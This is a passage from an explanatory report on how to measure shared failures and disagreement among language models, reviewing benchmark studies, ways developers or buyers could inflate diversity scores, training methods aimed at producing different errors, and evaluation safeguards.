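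Liu and colleagues then split the problems into easy, medium and hard thirds. The models were always both right or both wrong on the easy problems. Exactly one was right on 3% or fewer of the medium problems and on 15% to 16% of the hard ones. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models' diversity is concentrated on hard problems, but their figures also imply that both models failed on about 70% of the hard third, so joint failures there outnumbered correctness disagreements by more than four to one.

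The thirds are weak evidence for two reasons. Liu and colleagues sorted the problems by average reward, apparently using the same models' rewards. Any set of problems sorted this way will have an easy third with hardly any failures, and so hardly any disagreement. The figures for the thirds also don't match the totals. Exactly one model was right on about 6% of problems averaged across the thirds, but on 15% to 17% of the full set, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

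Another of their measurements avoids both problems. Each model made five attempts at each of 256 problems. The two smaller Qwen models both failed every attempt on 61 problems, and only one of the two ever solved another 16. For the other pair, the counts were 56 and 13. In both pairs, problems that neither model solved outnumbered those that only one solved by about four to one. Even on the 16 problems that only one Qwen model solved, that model was right on just 30 of its 80 attempts, so asking it once would often have produced a wrong answer.

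A comparison is fairer when the groups of items were defined before testing. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested six Chinese models on Bazi, a traditional system for interpreting a person's life from their time of birth. "Theory" questions ask about the rules, and "Case" questions ask for an interpretation of a birth chart. All the questions have four options.

| | Items | All six right | Some right | None right |
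|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1,454 | 58.8% | 36.6% | 4.6% |
| Case | 1,038 | 25.3% | 61.5% | 13.2% |
| Case questions on careers | 96 | 0% | 78.1% | 21.9% |
| Case questions on family relations | 96 | 0% | 78.1% | 21.9% |
| All items | 2,492 | 44.9% | 47.0% | 8.2% |

Every model was less accurate on Case questions than on Theory questions. The models disagreed more on Case questions but were also almost three times as likely to fail together, so an evaluator who looked only at disagreement might wrongly conclude that Case questions are where one model is most likely to be right when another is wrong. On the career questions, the six models were right 37% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, they would all fail on at most 6% of items, but they all failed on 22%.

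The answer key limits what this comparison can establish. A language model wrote and checked the answers, and human experts did not review all of them. Nearly half of the Case questions ask about an event in the chart owner's life, and every model did worse on these than on questions about how to interpret the rules. Li and Huang warn that competing schools of interpretation, ambiguous questions or wrong keys could explain the shared failures. Since Bazi has no proven ability to predict anything, a failure means only that a model's answer didn't match the key.

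Li and Huang also used the six models' results to shorten the test. On the original 3,000 items, all six models were right on 53%, none was right on 7%, and the models were divided on the other 40%. Li and Huang then removed 508 items, including 477 that every model had answered correctly. The share of items that divided the models rose to 47% simply because most of the removed items were easy.

### When most questions defeat every model

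Joint failure is much more common on the web-search questions in *HyperBrowseComp*, which are written to require a long search, for example through videos, scanned books or maps. The five models, three from OpenAI and two from Google, used their companies' own search tools and answered between 12% and 32% of the 423 questions correctly. The last column below shows how many questions would fall in each row if models with those accuracies failed independently.

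| | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| No model right | 244 | 130 |
| Exactly one right | 49 | 176 |
| Two or more right | 130 | 117 |

Questions that only one model solved were less than a third as common as they would be if the models succeeded independently. When two or more models solved a question, three did so on average. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, solved 134 questions, and the other four together solved only 45 of the 289 it missed. A user who ran all five would therefore gain at most 11 percentage points over using Gemini 3.7 Flash alone, and only by recognising the right answer whenever any model gave it.

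Several features of the test could have raised the number of shared failures. Models from one company share its search tool, so some of these failures may come from the tool. Replacing the companies' tools with a common one raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 19% to 27% and lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 32% to 22%. The test also excludes 77 of 500 candidate questions, mostly because two or more of seven models could answer them without web access. Two of those seven were also among the five models in the table. But this screening can't explain most of the result. Even if at least one of the five would have solved each of the 77 questions, all five would still have failed on 49% of the original set.

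The models' failures overlapped less with people's than with each other's. Native speakers of Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese tried 30 of the questions without help from AI. They got 15 right and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 13 right. Both were wrong on ten, close to the 8.5 expected if their failures were independent. With only 30 questions, this is weak evidence that a person may be a better check on such a model than another model would be. Human checking is slow, though, with a median of 55 minutes per attempt.

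On the Colombian law test, all 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 multiple-choice items, all were wrong on five, and some were right and others wrong on the remaining 205. The small number of items that every model missed doesn't show that the models have few weaknesses in common, because lucky guesses keep that number low when there are so many models.

The researchers behind *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also read the hardest items and suggested why the models failed them. Their explanations for the five that every model got wrong were:

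| Topic of the item | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Which authority handles consumer protection | The right option was "both" |
| Composition of Congress | The right option was "none" |
| Effect of an authority's silence | The question depended on a document missing from the prompt |
| Who may not receive state contracts | Ambiguous |
| When the law begins to protect life | Contested legal doctrine |

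Only the first two look like clear failures by the models, which tended to avoid such options in favour of more specific ones. Among the items that just one model got right, another needed the missing document, one depended on a court ruling too recent for the models to know about, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". As in Chen's corrected results, the items at the bottom of the table were often the least suitable for measuring shared weaknesses.

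### Shared errors that models repeat with confidence

On Colombian law, failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% on HELM. If five of six failing models choose the same option, 83% of them chose the most common wrong answer, but only 10 of the 15 pairs (67%) agree. An item that only one model fails could also count as 100% agreement. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated the average, so models may share wrong answers less often than 87% suggests.

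The paper also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers concluded that ability mattered more than developer. But the grouping counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so it can't show whether Opus shares more errors with Gemini than with Sonnet.

Models can be consistent even when they are wrong, which limits the use of consistency for detecting shared errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with data from 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who asked OpenAI models each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate overall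 and was less often both consistent and wrong.

Ding then asked three Claude models the same questions ten times each and compared each model's most common answer with GPT-4.1's on 46 questions. The last column shows the number of matching errors expected if the models' wrong answers were unrelated, given how often each model chose each letter when wrong.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
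|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 3.2 |

The excess is unlikely to be due to chance for Haiku and Sonnet, but could be for Opus. On these shared errors, GPT-4.1 repeated its answer about 85% of the time and the Claude models about 78%, so asking again would usually have given the same wrong answer.

GPT-4.1 and each Claude model gave the same answer to between 22 and 29 of the 46 questions. For Haiku and Sonnet, ten of those shared answers were wrong, or between 34% and 45%. These shared errors greatly weaken agreement between companies' models as evidence that an answer is correct.

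These numbers are small, and Ding calls the comparison exploratory. All four models got the same six of the 46 questions wrong, including one for which the key is B and every model chose D. If the key is wrong and the answer is D, all four models got that question right. The study also didn't grade the questions by difficulty, so it can't show whether the models shared errors because hard questions had tempting wrong options or because the models learned the same mistakes from similar training data. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and pairs of newer models may behave differently.

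Disagreement between models can still expose some errors that a model repeats consistently, though not errors that the models share. Ali found that the answers of two larger models flagged Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than 100 repeated answers from Qwen2.5-7B itself did. Ali chose this analysis after seeing the data, so the result needs confirmation, but it fits the other results.

### Disagreement from answer letters and test settings

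Some disagreement comes from the order of the answer options and has little to do with what the models know. Ding reordered the options in 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, although the uncertainty intervals for mini's two scores overlap. The content of mini's most common answer stayed the same across all the orders tested on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose D only about 15% or 16% of the time, regardless of its content. Two models that disagree on a question may therefore agree when the same options appear in another order.

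In Ali's study of 24 models, the main pattern beyond general ability followed the answer letter. Moving a question's right answer, say from B to C, can show whether such a pattern reflects knowledge or a preference for certain letters. If it reflects knowledge, the question should stay with the same group of questions. If it reflects a letter preference, the question should join those whose answers were originally at C. In Ali's data, the correlation with the new letter's group was 0.60 to 0.64, while the correlation with the question's own earlier position was between −0.06 and 0.16.

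An evaluator can also create shared failures by accident. Ali had individual models answer whole tests many times. When every answer had its own random seed (the number that determines a model's random choices), a model did not tend to get any group of questions right or wrong together. It did when all the questions in one run shared a seed or the same worked examples. Llama-3-8B, for instance, copied the answer letters from the examples. If an evaluator puts the same examples before every question for every model, some shared failures may come from the examples.

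A model can disagree with itself on many questions when a user changes a setting. Li and Huang ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on their original 3,000 questions with its reasoning mode on and off. Its accuracy was similar, at 77.0% with reasoning on and 75.5% with it off, but only one setting was right on 613 questions (20%), and both were wrong on 406. The overall difference was small because the reasoning mode raised accuracy on Theory questions by 6.5 percentage points but lowered it on Case questions by 3.7.

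### How the pattern should change as models improve

Item response theory predicts that correctness disagreement between equally able models is highest when item difficulty matches their ability. The results fit this prediction well for easy items. Models disagree little on items that nearly all of them can answer, as Meding and colleagues also found with image classifiers. For hard items, the result depends heavily on whether models can guess the right answer.

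On the web-search questions, where a guess is rarely right, the most common outcome was that every model failed. On the hardest Bazi questions, which had four options, the models split on 78% of items and all failed on 22%. Six models guessing at random would split on 82% and all fail on 18%. The real models were right more often than chance, so they weren't only guessing. But a high rate of disagreement on hard multiple-choice items is not evidence that one of the models knows the answer.

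Some of these findings also depend on who or what decided which items were hard:

| Finding | How the items were grouped |
|---|---|
| Almost all disagreement on MATH was in the hard third | Apparently by the results of the models under test |
| Bazi cases had more disagreement and more joint failure than theory | By type of question, before testing |
| Career and family questions were among the hardest Bazi cases | Categories set before testing, but singled out using the models' results |
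| Five models all failed on 244 of 423 web-search questions | No difficulty bands, but two of the five models helped to screen the questions |
| The hardest Colombian law items often had flaws | By the results of the models under test |

The first finding is the least secure. The last finding uses the tested models' results, but this isn't a problem because checking the items that models failed is a sensible way to find flaws in a test. The comparison between Theory and Case questions is the strongest evidence that harder tasks increase both disagreement and joint failure, though it comes from one unusual subject with an unreliable answer key.

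Several of these studies gave the same items to successive generations of models, but the results above don't show whether the newer models' disagreements were on harder items. So it remains a prediction that disagreement moves to harder items as models improve. The prediction is plausible, though. Liu and colleagues' small models both failed about a quarter of their MATH problems, whereas the best model in Chen's audited results scored 98.8% on a test from the same collection. Two models that strong would disagree on at most a few percent of such problems, and the third previously classed as hard would contain few failures of any kind. An evaluator comparing them would need harder problems to find out where they disagree and where they fail together.

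## Ways to raise a diversity score without reducing joint failure

A developer or buyer who aims for a high diversity score can get one without making joint failures rarer, and may do so unintentionally. The simplest way is to make one of the models worse.

### Adding errors to one model

The two models in pair H from the 1,000-item example, H1 and H2, are each wrong on 100 items, and they fail together on 50 hard ones. Suppose H2's developer makes a change that adds 50 errors, all on easy items that H1 gets right.

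| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| H1's accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| H2's accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Correctness disagreement | 10% | 15% |
| Error consistency | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Joint failures | 50 | 50 |

Observed agreement is now 0.85 and expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, so error consistency is 0.07 / 0.22 ≈ 0.32. Both scores make the pair look more diverse, although all 50 joint failures remain. If H2 made 400 extra errors instead of 50, error consistency would be zero, the value for independent models, and H2 would be right only half the time.

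H1 used to be right on 50 of H2's 100 errors and is now right on 100 of 150, so a seller could also truthfully report that the share of H2's errors H1 could correct has risen from 50% to 67%. This can also happen by accident, if a developer shrinks H2 to save money and then counts the extra disagreement as a benefit. Readers can detect the problem from the number of joint failures, which is still 50, or from each model's accuracy by band, since H2's accuracy on easy items has fallen from 94.4% to 88.9%.

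### Less obvious routes

A developer can use ambiguous items to produce the same change in the scores without any real mistakes. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) classifies 33% of a random sample from *BoolQ*, a set of yes-or-no questions, as ambiguous. If 50 of the easy items in the example have a second defensible answer that the key omits, the developer can train H2 to give that answer. Correcting the key restores H2's accuracy, but answer disagreement stays 50 items higher. An evaluator who reports disagreement on ambiguous items separately will see that the whole increase comes from those items.

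Guessing can lower even the recorded number of joint failures. Suppose the 50 hard items that both models fail have four options each, with the right answers spread evenly over the letters. If H1 always picks A on these items and H2 always picks D, exactly one model will be right on 25 of them, so the recorded joint failures will fall from 50 to 25. Giving credit only for answers that stay right when the options are reordered, as Ali did, brings the count back to 50.

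On questions without answer options, having models guess differently rarely produces the right answer, but it does make them give the same wrong answer less often. This would improve the main score in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which is how often two models agree when both are wrong. That has some value, because a person comparing the answers would see a conflict. But the share of hard items on which exactly one model is right would not change, so the second model would still supply no correct answers.

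Choosing a weak reference pool can make joint failures look less concentrated on hard items. Both models in Pair H fail on 50 of the 100 hard items. If a weak pool leads the evaluator to class 400 items as hard, including those 100, the joint failure rate in the hard band falls from 50% to 12.5%. Each model's accuracy in that band would also rise from 50% to about 83%, which suggests that most of the items in it are not hard for these models.

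The choice of model pool can also change how much similarity an evaluator expects. Tieman and Markou score a pair by how often both models give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong. They calculate the expected score by multiplying the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is, by how often the other models' wrong answers match. For two models that each fail 30% of questions independently, that chance is 0.09 / 0.51, or about 18%. The expected score is then 7% if the other models' wrong answers match 40% of the time, but 14% if they match 80% of the time. A pair that scored 14% would look twice as similar as expected with the first pool and exactly as similar as expected with the second. An evaluator could reveal this difference by reporting results from a second pool and listing the models in each.

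Tuning a model to a known set of hard items reduces joint failures only on that set. If H2 memorises the answers to 40 of the 50 items that both models failed, the pair's joint failure rate in the hard band drops to 10%, but the rate on new items of the same kind stays at 50%. Buyers can cause a milder version of this problem by trying many pairs and keeping the best. If 20 unrelated pairs all have a true joint failure rate of 30%, the best of them can be expected to show a rate of about 22% on 100 hard items by luck. In both cases, the useful figure is the joint failure rate on hard items that nobody used for training or selection.

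Someone who chooses consequence weights after seeing the results can decide which pool wins. In the earlier comparison, pool Y wins at any ratio below 10:1 and pool X at any ratio above it, so a seller of either pool would pick a ratio that favors it. The unweighted counts and the ratio at which the ranking changes show how much the ranking depends on the weights.

### Answers that only look different

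Some scores measure how differently models write, which a prompt can easily change. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) separates differences in wording from differences in approach to a maths problem. Grouping up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems by approach cost only about $7 per model. But the researchers left out problems with a pass rate below 20%, and two different approaches to a problem can both fail.

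Nogueira and colleagues compared the structure of programs as well as their failures. Programs from different models differed more than programs from the same model, but they still failed the same tests far more often than independent programs would. Majority voting among five versions raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91, and the benefit depended much more on the choice of models than on the programming language or the prompt. The researchers also read the code and found that even different patterns of failure often came from the same fault. Low overlap in failures on one set of tests may therefore make two programs look more different than they are.

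In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, changing the programming language often made no difference to which inputs a program failed on. Among 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs had at least one failure, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. A common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

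### Training models to disagree

Developers can also reward disagreement during training, a method researchers tested on image classifiers before they tried it on language models. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues trained 574 groups of networks, averaged each group's predictions, and varied how strongly training encouraged or discouraged disagreement. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 groups of small networks. But of 134 groups of large networks, 61% got worse and 29% showed no significant change. On ImageNet, the strongest encouragement lowered accuracy from 71.49% to 70.16%.

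Abe and colleagues attribute this to large networks usually being right and confident. If three networks each give the right class a probability of 0.99, they can only disagree more if at least one lowers that probability. If one drops to 0.5, the average falls to about 0.83, and if two drop far enough, the group's answer can change. The researchers also found that ordinary groups had already correctly classified most of the images on which disagreement increased most. Increasing disagreement only on the networks' errors would require knowing in advance where those errors were.

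Training a group to minimise its combined error can fail for a related reason. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) found that networks trained this way developed errors that cancelled out. For example, two models that both predict 100 can switch to 150 and 50, which makes them appear very diverse without changing their average. In tests on numerical predictions, removing each model's constant bias eliminated about half of the apparent diversity. On ImageNet, five jointly trained networks reached 62.7% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for five trained independently. Randomly leaving out some of the models can expose the problem, because the remaining models' errors no longer cancel.

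*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) tested a reward for disagreement on small language models. Two models shared the first 62.5% of their training and then trained separately, with one rewarded for predicting differently from the other. The table gives results for the smallest models, which have about 2.8 million parameters. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Spread is the two models' average loss minus the loss of their combined predictions.

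| | Average loss of the two models | Spread | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared early training, no reward | 1.542 | 0.007 | 1.535 |
| Shared early training, with reward | 1.554 | 0.020 | 1.534 |
| Separate training from the start | 1.542 | 0.030 | 1.512 |

Across four model sizes, the reward made the spread 2.3 to 2.7 times as large, but worse individual predictions cancelled 93% to 106% of the gain. Training the models separately from the start produced more disagreement without making either model worse. The largest model had about 51 million parameters, and the researchers trained one rewarded pair at each size, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that people use.

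Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tried several other methods on small language models. One penalised similarity between the models' internal representations, the patterns of numbers that a network computes from its input. The similarity score fell, but further tests suggested that the models' outputs had hardly changed. Other methods rewarded different predictions, or gave more weight to text that an earlier model had predicted badly. None clearly beat groups of models that differed only in their random starting points. Yunis suggests that the methods couldn't distinguish differing predictions that were correct from those that were wrong.

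### Methods that do produce different errors

The same penalty on similar representations worked for image networks. Yunis trained groups of networks on one set of photographs and tested how well their combined representations could be used to classify another set. Accuracy was 35.7% with the penalty, up from 29.8% for groups trained without it.

A simpler experiment by Yunis shows more directly how models can come to fail on different items. Each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photo of a car or truck, and either half was enough to classify it. Ordinary networks used only the digit. Yunis trained a series of networks, preventing each from using the strongest patterns in the weights of earlier ones, and the later networks relied heavily on the photo. Replacing the digit with the other class's digit made the early networks wrong nearly every time, but the later ones much less often.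 The later networks were also less accurate on ordinary test pictures, and the method brought no clear gain on larger networks.

Abe and colleagues found that, among groups whose members performed equally well on average, those that mixed architectures did slightly better than those that used only one. But choosing stronger networks helped much more, even though stronger networks disagreed less.

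*Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (2026) compared the errors of all 32,640 pairs among 256 small expert models, after removing the average difficulty of each piece of text. Averaging two experts' predictions helped more when their remaining errors were less alike. Differences that difficulty doesn't explain can therefore be useful, though this result doesn't show how to create them.

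Other methods train language models for different roles. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), copies of one base model learned to generate or criticise answers. Over five rounds of training on maths problems, performance kept improving, while diversity held steady on one measure and rose on another. When a single model was trained instead, diversity dropped sharply. *LLMBoost* (2025) trains each model to correct the errors of the one before it, but the paper's main theoretical analysis assumes that these corrections work. To show that either method reduces joint failure, an evaluator would have to count how often all the models fail the same hard problems.

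In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) aim to reduce joint failure directly. They require every model to be accurate and ask how often all of them misclassify the same case. If each model has a 20% chance of misclassifying a particular person, two models trained on independent data will both misclassify that person only 4% of the time. In a simplified setting, training two models on separate halves of the data can give a better guarantee against joint failure than training one model on all of it and using it twice.

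No training method can recover information that is missing from the data. If a group makes up one in 1,000 people, a sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance. When the group is missing, every model trained on that sample may fail on people in that group, however many models there are. Cohen and colleagues leave training methods that directly penalise shared errors to future work.

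### Safeguards and their limits

Using joint failure as the main figure removes the reward for adding errors, because new errors can never lower it. The figure should be the joint failure rate on hard items, since the overall rate is the same for pairs H and E. Lucky guesses and extra models can still lower it, and it doesn't measure whether a system can find the right answer when one model has it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the majority vote was wrong far more often than all the models were wrong on the same question. Reports should therefore also give the error rate of the complete system.

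Requiring a minimum accuracy in each band catches models that someone has made worse to increase disagreement. This works less well if the minimum is far below a model's actual accuracy. With a minimum of 90% on easy items, H2 could still add 40 errors before failing the check. But a high minimum can exclude a specialist that is poor at easy items but solves hard ones that the other models miss. An evaluator can make an exception for such a model if it reduces joint failures on new hard items.

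The evaluator should hide those items from developers and buyers until after the test. Even then, people who see the score after each attempt can gradually tune their models to the hidden set, so the evaluator has to replace it from time to time. Running the test through a developer's service may also reveal the questions to that developer. Because outsiders can't check a hidden answer key, someone independent of both the developer and the evaluator should audit it.

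Publishing the weights and the cut-offs between difficulty bands before testing helps, but a seller who already knows where a pool tends to fail can still propose weights that favour it. The people failures would harm should therefore make the final decision on the weights and cut-offs.
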